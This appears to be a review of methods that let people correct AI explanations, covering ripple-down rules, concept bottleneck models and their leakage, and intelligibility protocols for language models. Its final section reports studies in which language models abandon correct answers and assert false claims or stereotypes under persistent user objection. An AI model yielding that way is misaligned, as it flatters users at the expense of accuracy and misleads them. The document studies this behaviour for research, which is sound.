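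Suppose a laboratory system has the rule "if TSH is above 5, comment that the thyroid may be underactive". TSH is a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and it rises when the thyroid produces too little thyroxine. The system has stored the case that led to the rule, and a new case arrives.

| | Stored case | New case |
|---|---|---|
| TSH now | 12 | 12 |
| TSH at the previous test | 11 | 40 |
| Thyroxine | 8 (low) | 15 (normal) |

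1. The new case satisfies the rule, so the system produces the comment about an underactive thyroid.
2. The pathologist rejects it. She sees that TSH has dropped steeply and wants the comment "consistent with response to treatment".
3. The system displays the two cases side by side and asks what separates them.
4. She chooses "TSH has fallen by more than 20", which is true of the new case and false of the stored one.
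5. The system attaches an exception to the original rule: if TSH has fallen by more than 20, give her comment instead. It stores the new case with the exception.
6. The next case with a high TSH satisfies the original rule and moves on to the exception. If it satisfies that as well, it gets the new comment, and otherwise it keeps the old one.

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. *RDR slides*, a set of lecture notes, describes how a case ripples down through the rules and takes its conclusion from the last rule it satisfies. When a case needs a comment but gets none, the pathologist adds a rule at the point where the case stopped.

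The pathologist only has to identify one relevant difference between two patients, which is much easier than defining "response to treatment" in general. On *Paul Compton's home page*, the computer scientist, who has worked on the method for some thirty years, says it aims to keep changes from damaging what the system already does well and from getting harder as the system grows. In the simple version above, however, the check covers only the stored case. A patient whose TSH has fallen from 60 to 35 but whose thyroxine is still very low would also get the comment about treatment, even if the old comment was better. The pathologist would have to notice this and add another exception.

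*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a survey of systems in routine use, reports that a trainee chemical pathologist built about 2,000 rules for PEIRS, only about 200 of them before the system went into service. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day. The system went out of use after about four years because the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

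### The limits of a fixed vocabulary

PEIRS's developers chose its features at the start. A pathologist could combine them with operators such as "maximum", "average" and "net change" but could not add a new kind of information, so no rule could separate two patients with the same measurements. For example, one patient may have a mildly underactive thyroid and no treatment, while another may have skipped her tablets for weeks and taken them just before the test. Both can have a high TSH and normal thyroxine. The pathologist may see that the comment is wrong for one of them but be unable to correct it.

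Srinivasan and colleagues also mention that PEIRS couldn't form its own hypotheses. Every conclusion came from a pathologist, so the system couldn't suggest anything new when the pathologist was uncertain.

Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that members of the PEIRS group helped found, relaxed some of these restrictions. Its software can attach several independent comments to a case, where PEIRS could give only one. It also has a language in which users describe new features to extract from the data. The survey reports more than 800 sets of rules in use, the largest with about 16,000 rules, and a median time of a minute or two to add a rule. In one set that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and 10 or fewer in later years. This suggests that people can keep making corrections for years without spending much time on them. Many of the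 survey's figures come from the company, though, and Compton holds a small share in it. The company's customers also issue more than 80 percent of patient-specific reports without a human check, which saves work but leaves no reviewer to object to the comments in those reports.

Compton also describes wrapping ripple-down rules around another system, including one built by machine learning. The underlying system supplies the default answer, and an expert's exception overrides it. A 2023 project on credit risk used this approach to correct a model on cases where it had too few training examples. The approach is a more structured version of the rule layer by Daly and colleagues.

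A wrapper would not have helped with the X-ray, however, because exception rules can only correct what a system concludes from the features it detects. The obvious rule, "if there is air-space opacification, diagnose Covid", depends on the same detector that missed the opacification.

### Turning an expert's reason into a new feature

Argument-based machine learning lets experts add features during training. Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, used this method to teach a program the chess concept of a "bad bishop", roughly a bishop hemmed in by its own pawns. Two strong players had judged 200 positions from real games, half for training and half for testing. The initial features came from an existing chess program.

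1. The program learns a set of rules from the examples.
2. It finds the example that its rules predict worst and asks the expert why this example belongs to its class.
3. If the expert's reason refers to an existing feature, the researchers attach it to the example as an argument. If it refers to anything else, they program a new feature first.
4. The program learns again, with the requirement that at least one rule for this example must include the argument among its conditions.
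5. It looks for a counter-example, a position from the opposite class that the new argument has made it more likely to misjudge. The expert explains the difference between the two positions, and this becomes part of the argument.

The first position that the program gave the players to explain contained a bishop that was not bad. They said that pawns did not seriously restrict its movement. The program's existing feature for the bishop's mobility counted every piece in the way, so the researchers programmed a new one that counted only pawns. The program then found a bad bishop that scored well on this feature. The players pointed out that more pawns stood on squares of its colour, some of them in the centre, and this became another feature. With both features in the argument, the program produced a rule that covered 39 training positions without an error.

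Five new features and eight rounds of questions raised accuracy on the test positions from 72 to 95 percent. The two players co-wrote the paper and judged the test positions themselves, so the accuracy measures how well the program learned their own idea of a bad bishop.

One of their reasons never became a feature. They said that a certain bishop was not bad because, together with the queen, it might create serious threats against the opposing king. Možina and colleagues considered the reason entirely relevant but practically impossible to translate, since it would have taken several very sophisticated features. The program moved on to another counter-example. Doctors' reasons, too, are often correct and clear to a colleague but very hard to compute.

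The method has also worked in medicine. *Elicitation of neurological knowledge with argument-based machine learning* describes a model for diagnosing types of tremor, built with a neurologist's arguments and data from 122 patients. The model was 91 percent accurate, and neurologists judged all 13 of its final rules appropriate for explaining its decisions. The 2024 survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* includes a 2020 study by Shao and colleagues that applied a related approach to images. On three datasets, that approach improved accuracy on new images and on ones the classifier had got wrong.

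In the chess study, the experts answered the program's questions about a position but were not asked to respond to its reasons. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a variant, machine coaching, that is closer to an interactive explanation loop because the person argues in response to the program's explanation. The person may accept the prediction and dispute only an intermediate concept, as the radiologist did in a few of the X-ray cases.

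### How much does added knowledge help?

The largest set of results comes from drug design, where models predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. Srinivasan and colleagues report experiments on 73 datasets in which researchers gave neural networks about 100 human-selected definitions of chemical groups and ring structures.

| Type of network | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
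| Multilayer perceptron | 71 | 0 | 2 |
| Graph neural network | 63 | 9 | 1 |

The graph neural networks may have benefited slightly less often because they already had much of the molecules' structure. They work on the atoms and the bonds between them, while a multilayer perceptron takes a plain list of features. The definitions described things that were present in the molecules but not named in the models' input, so the results apply to unnamed features rather than missing data. They are counts of datasets and don't show how large the improvements were. The researchers also supplied the knowledge in advance, which is easier than extracting it from objections to individual predictions.

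Correct knowledge can also make a model worse. In a 1995 study of toxicity, Srinivasan and others gave the same knowledge, in the same form, to two rule-learning programs in four stages. The second stage made one program more accurate and the other less accurate. The third stage didn't change the first program's accuracy but improved the second's. A clinician who adds a true and relevant feature therefore can't assume the model will improve, and somebody has to test the revised model before it replaces the old one.

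### What clinicians ask for now

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) asked five experienced gastroenterologists to assess explanations of a neural network that finds abnormalities in endoscopy images. One of the methods, TCAV, lets a person define a concept by choosing example images, then measures how much that concept matters to the network's classifications. The study used only two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument", and the feedback included a suggestion for more specialised ones, such as the surface structure of a polyp.

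Adding a concept to a TCAV explanation is easy, but it doesn't change the network. It also gives doctors more to read during a procedure, and most of them wanted a single, simple explanation. One wanted none. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations were not ready for the clinic but could help developers. One explanation, for example, showed that the network used an on-screen display of the endoscope's position when it classified images as normal.

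Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about AI tools for reading chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with AI every day and had each used such a tool for four years. They treated a way to give feedback as a "must-have", and their requests match all three meanings of a missing feature.

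They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was and perhaps add a short comment. They had in mind recurring mistakes in which the tool misreads a feature, such as flagging the shadow of a nipple or the wires of a heart monitor. Some wanted the tool to distinguish between kinds of lesion, such as calcified nodules and soft-tissue masses, which may require new concepts. They also warned that a finding of tuberculosis can mislead if the tool doesn't have the patient's history, which no correction to the image model can supply.

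In the meantime, the radiologists adapt to the tool. Several described learning where it tends to go wrong and checking those findings more carefully. This protects patients as long as the radiologist has that experience, but a new colleague has to learn where the tool goes wrong from the beginning.

The interviews show what people want, but not whether it would work, because nobody tested a feedback feature. Finding out whether specialists' corrections improve a model takes experiments, such as a later one with neuroradiologists. The AI experts considered a simple "right" or "wrong" too little to learn from, and wanted doctors to give the type of error, the anatomical region and the cause. But one of them pointed out that a single extra click per task means 100 extra clicks for a doctor who repeats the task 100 times. The radiologists in the study each read about 31 chest X-rays a day.

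## Can a correction change the concepts a model uses?

A person can overwrite the Covid tool's score for air-space opacification because the tool computes a separate score labelled as that finding. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to diagnosis without computing anything that reliably matches a finding a doctor would name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks that compute such findings and let people overwrite them (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020).

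### Overwriting a concept

A concept bottleneck model has a detector, which turns the input into a score for each concept, and a predictor, which computes the answer from those scores alone. Developers need examples labelled with both concepts and answers to train the model.

Suppose a model decides whether a bird belongs to a certain species. The predictor gives "striped wing" a weight of 3 and "long beak" a weight of −2, and adds a bias of −0.5. For one photograph, the detector scores the striped wing at 0.2 and the long beak at 0.7. The total is 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −1.3, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.21. A birdwatcher sees that the wing is striped and sets that score to 1. The total rises to 1.1 and the probability to about 0.75.

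This is a case-level update because neither the detector nor the predictor has changed. If the next photograph shows another bird of this species in the same poor light, the detector will again score its wing at 0.2, and the probability will be 0.21.

Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on about 36,000 knee X-rays, with a model that used ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. Replacing two of the concept scores with their true values cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The corrections came from a simulated user who looked up the dataset's annotations. For the birds, this simulation was generous because it assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species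 look the same.

Bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the X-rays but less accurate on the birds, where the error rate rose from 17.5 percent to between 19.9 and 24.3 percent, depending on how Koh and colleagues trained the model. The bottleneck also gave some protection against confounds. When they gave each species its own kind of background in training and a different one in the test, the ordinary network got 63 percent of the birds wrong and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 percent. The background is a poor clue to a concept because many species share the concept, so it appears against many backgrounds.

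In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, and a text classifier predicts the answer from it. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. However, each concept was chosen by looking up the correct class, so a person who doesn't already know the answer might improve accuracy by less.

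### Making the correction last

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, object that a correction is normally used once and then discarded. Their system adds a memory to the model and leaves its weights unchanged.

1. When a person corrects a case, the system stores the correction together with the detector's internal encoding of the image.
2. For each new image, it measures how far the encoding is from the stored ones.
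3. If the nearest one is within a set distance, it applies the stored correction. Otherwise it leaves the scores as they are.

The second bird in poor light would then be marked as striped automatically. If the distance limit is too large, birds without stripes will be marked as striped too, so Steinmann and colleagues choose the largest limit at which reused corrections do not lower accuracy on known data.

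The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on the corrected cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for both approaches. In the digit tasks, the model must decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the concept is the digit itself.

| Test | Uncorrected | Memory | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, one of them rare in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
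| Digits with a colour confound | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

Retraining did better than the memory on two of the three tests, and by a wide margin on the confound. The memory only helps with cases close to a stored one, whereas retraining can change how the detector treats colour in general. On the bird photographs that the memory matched to stored cases, accuracy rose from 5 to 89 percent. But these were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the photographs with stored corrections, so similar cases were easy to find.

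The memory does have practical advantages, because it takes effect at once and a person can look through it and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong. There is no simple way to do that with a retrained network. Steinmann and colleagues therefore regard the two methods as complementary. Their simulated users never gave a wrong correction, so the experiments don't show how much damage one would do before somebody deleted it.

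These methods correct what the detector finds, but the predictor may also rely on the wrong concept. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) addresses this with a neuro-symbolic model. A neural network lists the objects it recognises and their properties, and a second component reasons about the list.

Suppose that all training pictures of one class contain a large cube, which always happens to be grey. Highlighted pixels would mark the cube whether the model relied on its size or its colour, as with the red sports car. An explanation that lists "large", "cube" and "grey" lets a person reject "grey" alone. Training then penalises reliance on that property, much as the gradient penalty does for pixels, so the correction makes a lasting change to how the model uses its concepts. On a set of images built to contain confounds, this kind of feedback steered the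 model away from confounds that visual explanations could not identify.

### Choosing what to ask

People are unlikely to check 112 attributes for every bird. Koh and colleagues used held-out data to set a fixed order of concepts for the X-rays, but they asked about the birds' attributes in random order, and many of the questions were probably irrelevant.

A system could ask about the concept it is least sure of, or about the one whose answer would change the prediction most. In the bird example, the two rules lead to different questions. The beak's score of 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than the wing's 0.2, so the model is less sure about the beak. The table shows how each answer would change the original probability of 0.21.

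| Concept | Probability if present | Probability if absent | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped wing (score 0.2) | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Long beak (score 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The expected change is the sum of the shifts, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to that answer. For the wing, this is 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 0.17. By this rule, the system should ask about the wing first, because a striped wing would overturn the prediction, even though the detector rates it as unlikely.

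Steinmann and colleagues used a selection method by Shin and colleagues on the bird photographs. Correcting 10 of the 28 groups of attributes gave about 60 percent of the possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added almost nothing. The method in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) also considers how hard each answer is to get, which matters when a person can judge one concept at a glance but needs a laboratory test for another.

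The system also has to choose which cases to show. Systems often choose cases where the model's confidence is low, while Steinmann and colleagues' memory flags cases that resemble earlier mistakes. One can compare the two methods by how often each ranks a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. On ordinary bird photographs, the rate was 85 percent for the memory and 84 percent for the model's confidence. With a confound in the training photographs, the rates were 85 and 77 percent, with a few examples without the confound available to both methods.

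### A conversation that repairs both parts

*Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Edinburgh that learns to recognise types of toy truck from a teacher. The system starts with the information that trucks have a load and a cabin, but not which types of truck exist or which parts define them.

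In each round, the teacher shows a truck and asks what it is. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and asks for the reason. The system might reply that it classified the truck as a dump truck because of its dumper, and point to the part it identified as the dumper. The teacher's next reply depends on this explanation.

- If the part is not a dumper, the teacher says so, and the system stores that part as a counter-example to "dumper".
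- If it is a dumper but container trucks have dumpers too, the teacher says this and adds what does separate the two types, namely their cabins. The system stores these statements as rules.
- If the system cannot give a reason, the teacher states the rules that distinguish the two types.

All these corrections last. The counter-examples improve how well the system detects parts, and the rules change what it concludes from those parts. Park and colleagues compared three versions of the system: one that received only the correct type, one that also received rules, and one that also explained itself and had its explanations corrected. They counted mistakes over 120 rounds and averaged the results over 30 runs. The teacher followed a fixed script and was always right.

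When four types of truck differed only in their load and the part detector was poor at first, the version with explanations made the fewest mistakes and the version with only the types made the most. With five types and two kinds of cabin to tell apart, the system did worse with rules but no explanations than with no rules at all. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because the cabins look very similar. A rule about cabins does harm if the system keeps mistaking one cabin for the other. Correcting the system's explanations fixed enough of these errors to give it a slight advantage again.

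When the part detector was good, rules alone helped, and the further benefit from explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). That further benefit was significant with a poor detector (p = 0.015) and a medium one (p = 0.005).

### Editing one explanation together

Weld and Bansal doubted that there was any general way to carry edits from a simplified explanation back to the network behind it. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for small decision trees. Its system, CoExplain, shows people a tree that approximates a neural network, lets them edit the tree, and converts the edited tree into a new network.

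Each test in the tree, such as "living area above 200 square metres", becomes a pair of neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". If a path through the tree requires two tests, with values p and q, another neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only when both values are 1. The output neuron for each answer adds up the values of the paths that lead to it, up to a maximum of 1. Since the result is a neural network, ordinary training can improve it. The user can let training adjust only the thresholds or also reorganise the tree, and can set how far the result may depart from their original tree. CoExplain then fits a new tree to the retrained network and shows it next to the user's own tree. The user can accept all or part of the new tree.

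Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 university participants on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. They set up a disagreement by training the AI on one part of the data and giving participants a guideline rule derived from another. One group could only read the AI's tree, another could write and edit a tree by hand, and a third used CoExplain. Participants then predicted the AI's answers.

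| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers predicted correctly, income (%) | 77.1 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| AI's answers predicted correctly, house prices (%) | 61.9 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| AI's answers predicted correctly, heart disease (%) | 74.4 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| AI's accuracy on its original data (%) | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data (%) | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
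| Editing time (minutes) | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

The first three rows are for trials in which people could see the explanation. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to active learning, since people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. This may explain part of the gains, but the groups were also predicting different models. The readers predicted an AI that contradicted the rule they had just been taught, while the editors predicted an AI built from rules they had written. One participant explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." The study shows that people can predict a model they have shaped, but it doesn't show that editing helps them understand other models.

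Rewriting the tree by hand also lowered the AI's accuracy on its original data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain recovered about half of this. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. The gain on the guideline data is uncertain, because the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant on that measure.

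Each task had only four or five attributes, such as age and cholesterol, which came straight from a table. So participants could change how the model used an attribute but did not need to correct how it measured one.

### When a score carries more than its name

All these methods depend on a score labelled "striped wing" measuring striped wings. An early paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021), reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The general problem is called leakage. If developers train the detector and predictor together, the detector's scores can come to carry extra information that helps the predictor find the answer.

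Suppose two species both have striped wings, and no other concept tells them apart. The detector gives striped wings a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.6 for the second. Both scores count as "present", so the detector is always right about the concept. The predictor multiplies the score by 20, subtracts 15 and converts the result to a probability that the bird is the first species. This probability is 0.95 for a score of 0.9 and 0.05 for a score of 0.6, so the model identifies both species well. A birdwatcher now sees a bird of the second species, notices the score of 0.6 and sets it to 1, because the wing is plainly striped. The correction is accurate, but it raises the probability of the first species to 0.99, so the model now misidentifies the bird.

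Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this for each concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the model's score for the concept, cᵢ is the concept's true value and y is the correct answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer with no other information, and I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, the true value doesn't help identify the species because both have stripes, but the score is enough to identify it with certainty. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A companion measure captures the information that the scores carry about each other.

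A model's accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues picked three pairs of models, trained on artificial data, that were almost equally accurate on both concepts and answers. They then corrected every concept and compared the results with those of a predictor trained on the true concepts. In each pair, one model matched that predictor, while the other fell short by 14, 30 or 67 percentage points. Before the corrections, the worst of these models had recognised every concept and given every answer correctly. They chose the pairs to illustrate the problem, but leakage also correlated with worse results after correction on real data, at 0.72 for bird photographs and 0.49 for skin lesions.

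Koh and colleagues had already seen a milder case. When they trained the two parts of the X-ray model together and gave the concepts very little weight in the loss, correcting the concepts made the model's grades slightly less accurate.

An incomplete list of concepts is another cause. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may learn to encode information about spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses.

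### Removing the hidden information, or making it harmless

The most direct remedy is to train the two parts separately and round every score to 0 or 1. In the two-species example, 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the hidden signal, but the model can no longer distinguish the species. Koh and colleagues found a milder trade-off on the X-rays, where the separately trained model did slightly worse than the others before correction but better once every concept was correct.

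Giving the concepts more weight in the loss also reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero and that too much weight made the model perform poorly at the task. Adding the missing concepts addresses the cause of leakage, but requires the extra labelling described for clinical features. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses methods that limit how much information can pass through each score. It also criticises concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, because the extra capacity tends to increase leakage.

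However, a low leakage score is not enough to make a model correctable. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so correcting those concepts would not change the answer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be harmless and is often necessary, since real lists of concepts are rarely complete. The proposed training penalizes wrong answers on examples in which every concept has been set to its true value. The predictor then has to use corrected concepts, and any leaked information has to remain after the correction.

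In one test, a model had only 22 bird concepts, plus 500 unnamed numbers that could also carry information. Trained with the new loss, it identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for a model without leakage, and correcting its concepts improved its accuracy further. On average, 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species were also among the top five concepts for the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when it was trained without the new loss.

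This largely answers the objection that correcting a leaky model is futile. But a person still can't see in the explanation, or overwrite, a wrong reason hidden among the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may learn confounds this way, but considers this a general problem of neural networks and adds that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either. This is a reasonable defence of the model's accuracy, but it leaves a serious problem for an interactive explanation loop, because finding such reasons is one of the loop's main purposes.

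Similar questions arise for large language models, which start without a list of concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search a model's internal activity for features that each respond to a single concept. They can then change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature, which is called steering. Espinosa Zarlenga likens this to intervening on a concept and cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which steering produced targeted changes. Steering supplies only the update step of the loop. The system would also have to present the feature as a reason for a particular answer, let a person dispute that reason, and show a new explanation after the change. As with the striped wing, the person would also need to know that the feature carries only the information its label suggests.

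## What happens when a person disputes a language model's reasons?

People can dispute a language model's reasons in ordinary prose, though the model has no list of concepts for them to overwrite. If someone types "that isn't the reason", the model answers within seconds, often with an apology and a new explanation. This reply is hard to interpret, because the objection may have helped the model find a mistake, or the model may tend to agree with people who object.

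### Four ways to answer an explanation

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) sets out a protocol for such exchanges. It treats both the person and the machine as agents that predict, explain and learn. Each compares the other's prediction and explanation with its own and replies with one of four tags.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
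|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| Predictions differ | Revise or refute | Reject |

If only the predictions or only the explanations agree, the receiver first tries to learn from the message. It then sends "revise" if its new prediction and explanation both agree with the other side's, and "refute" otherwise. Every message also contains the sender's current prediction and explanation. Two other tags, "init" and "term", open and close the session.

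Suppose a language model is helping a mechanic with a car that won't start.

1. Init: the model diagnoses a flat battery and gives the battery's age as the reason.
2. Refute: the mechanic agrees that the battery is flat, but she knows it is new. Her explanation is that the alternator has stopped charging it.
3. Revise: the model keeps its diagnosis and now attributes it to the alternator.
4. Ratify: the mechanic agrees with both the diagnosis and the reason.
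5. Term: she ends the session.

Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility by the tags alone. A session is one-way intelligible for the mechanic if she sends "ratify" or "revise" at least once and never sends "reject". It is one-way intelligible for the model if the model's tags meet the same condition. If both are true, as they are here, the session is two-way intelligible.

The terms "strong" and "ultra-strong" come from Donald Michie, who in 1988 called a learning system strong if it could explain what it had learned, and ultra-strong if it could also teach people to perform better. In the protocol, a system is strongly intelligible for a person if every session is one-way intelligible for that person. It is ultra-strongly intelligible if the person also revises at least once.

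*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to single sessions instead. A session is strong for one side if, between the opening and closing messages, that side sends only "ratify" and "revise". It is ultra-strong if that side also sends "revise" at least once. The car session is ultra-strong for the model but not even strong for the mechanic, because she sent a refutation.

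A refutation alone doesn't count as a sign of understanding, because the tag can't show whether the person understood the explanation and disagreed or couldn't follow it. This standard is stricter than the one in the earlier work on Covid X-rays, which held that people who can refute an explanation must have understood it.

The "revise" tag is easier to get. A model that adopts whatever people tell it will always receive the tag, because the criterion is whether its new answer agrees with theirs. The protocol assumes that agents revise only when doing so should improve their performance, but the tags don't show whether it did.

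### Twenty X-rays and twenty molecules

Mestha and colleagues tested the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. The model diagnosed 20 X-rays, four for each of five conditions, and a database of expert diagnoses and reports stood in for the radiologist. The model also proposed ways to synthesise 20 small drug molecules. A chemist among the paper's authors assessed these proposals in the main run, and the team repeated the experiment with two chemists who had different levels of training. The model opened each session, which could last up to ten messages.

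| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Molecules, main run | Molecules, chemist 1 | Molecules, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the model | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

In the main run with molecules, the chemist and the model agreed within three messages in 8 sessions, and reached agreement in 7 more after some refutations and revisions. So objections in plain language sometimes led to a shared answer. The sessions that were strong for the human side were the ones in which both sides agreed immediately, and the human side never revised in any session. The chemists could have revised, but the human side in the X-ray sessions was a fixed database, which could not.

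The high rates of two-way intelligibility are less impressive than they look. A single "reject" disqualifies a session, but the software didn't allow this tag until a session had reached a minimum length. Before that, even complete disagreement produced a "refute" or a "revise". The software also applied "revise" more loosely than the original protocol, counting any change from the model's previous answer, whether or not it brought the model closer to the person's view.

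The study by Mestha and colleagues had other limits. They used a second language model to judge whether two explanations agreed, tested only 20 cases per task, and did not compare the protocol with an ordinary conversation. The chemist with less chemical expertise had more intelligible sessions than the other. The researchers attributed this to chance, since the model can propose very different plans for the same molecule.

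In the controlled experiments, the model could revise only if this improved its accuracy on a validation set, a separate group of cases with known answers. Its performance improved as sessions got longer. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check, and an exchange there could count as intelligible for the model without improving its performance. Mestha and colleagues call this paradoxical, but it seems less so if "revise" mainly measures agreement, since a model can agree with a chemist who is wrong. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of protocols for communication between agents, describes the purpose of this protocol as capturing and measuring mutual understanding, but a model can agree with a chemist without understanding her.

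### Who should give way?

A validation set requires known answers, which people in a conversation rarely have. Without them, somebody has to decide how much weight to give a correction. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, approach this through belief revision, a branch of logic about adding new information to a set of beliefs without leaving contradictions. They represent a classifier with rules, some recording known cases and others giving general explanations, and treat the person's feedback as another rule.

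Suppose a loan model has the general rule "approve anyone who earns more than 40,000". One of its recorded cases is an approved applicant who earns 50,000 and once defaulted on a loan. A user objects that the model should refuse anyone who has defaulted. Rago and Martinez distinguish three settings, which would resolve this conflict differently.

| Setting | Priority | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
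| A developer corrects a model under construction | The feedback | The new rule applies to everyone, and the recorded approval becomes a refusal |
| Several experts evaluate a model before release | Neither | The recorded approval stands. The new rule applies to incomes below 50,000, and the old rule gives way there |
| Many users comment on a model already in service | The existing rules | The new rule applies only to incomes up to 40,000 |

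Classical belief revision has a principle called success, which requires the system to always accept new information. Rago and Martinez keep this requirement for the developer and weaken it for the other two settings, where the system might accept feedback only when it is consistent with the existing rules, accept or reject it as a whole, or accept part of it. They warn that accepting part of a correction can introduce bias. For example, if the system narrows a rule to cover only one ethnic minority, it treats that group differently from everyone else, which the user never asked for.

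In all three settings, they want the system to discard an existing rule only if it conflicts with the feedback, which protects everything the user didn't mention.

These revisions change the rules that represent the model, but not the model itself. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring how well the rules still match the model. If the rule about defaults covers 50 known applicants and the model refuses 30 of them, the rule's coherence with the model is 0.6. Developers could treat low coherence as a sign that the model needs retraining. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. It also prioritises feedback mainly by the setting, so a well-argued objection from a member of the public starts with less weight than a careless one from a developer.

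### How often do models give way when they shouldn't?

Language models don't normally have an explicit policy like this. How readily they give way depends on their training, and they often give way too readily. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to go along with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it changes a wrong answer to a right one.

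*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model responds when a mistaken user keeps objecting. Another language model played the user, who defended a false claim with a new argument each turn and never conceded. Each conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model collapsed, meaning it asserted the false claim in its own voice. The test used 100 questions based on false facts and 100 based on stereotypes.

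| Collapses (%) | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the model's first reply already failed to take the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have affected its own score, though a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts. Few people would object 24 times in a row, so the results after five turns are probably the better guide to ordinary use. Emotional appeals were the simulated user's most effective tactic, weakening the model's position in 44.3 percent of the turns that used them.

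Whether a model changes its verdict also depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral scenarios. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to separate the objection's effect from the model's ordinary inconsistency. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another, the difference was 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a difference of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 for the mild question.

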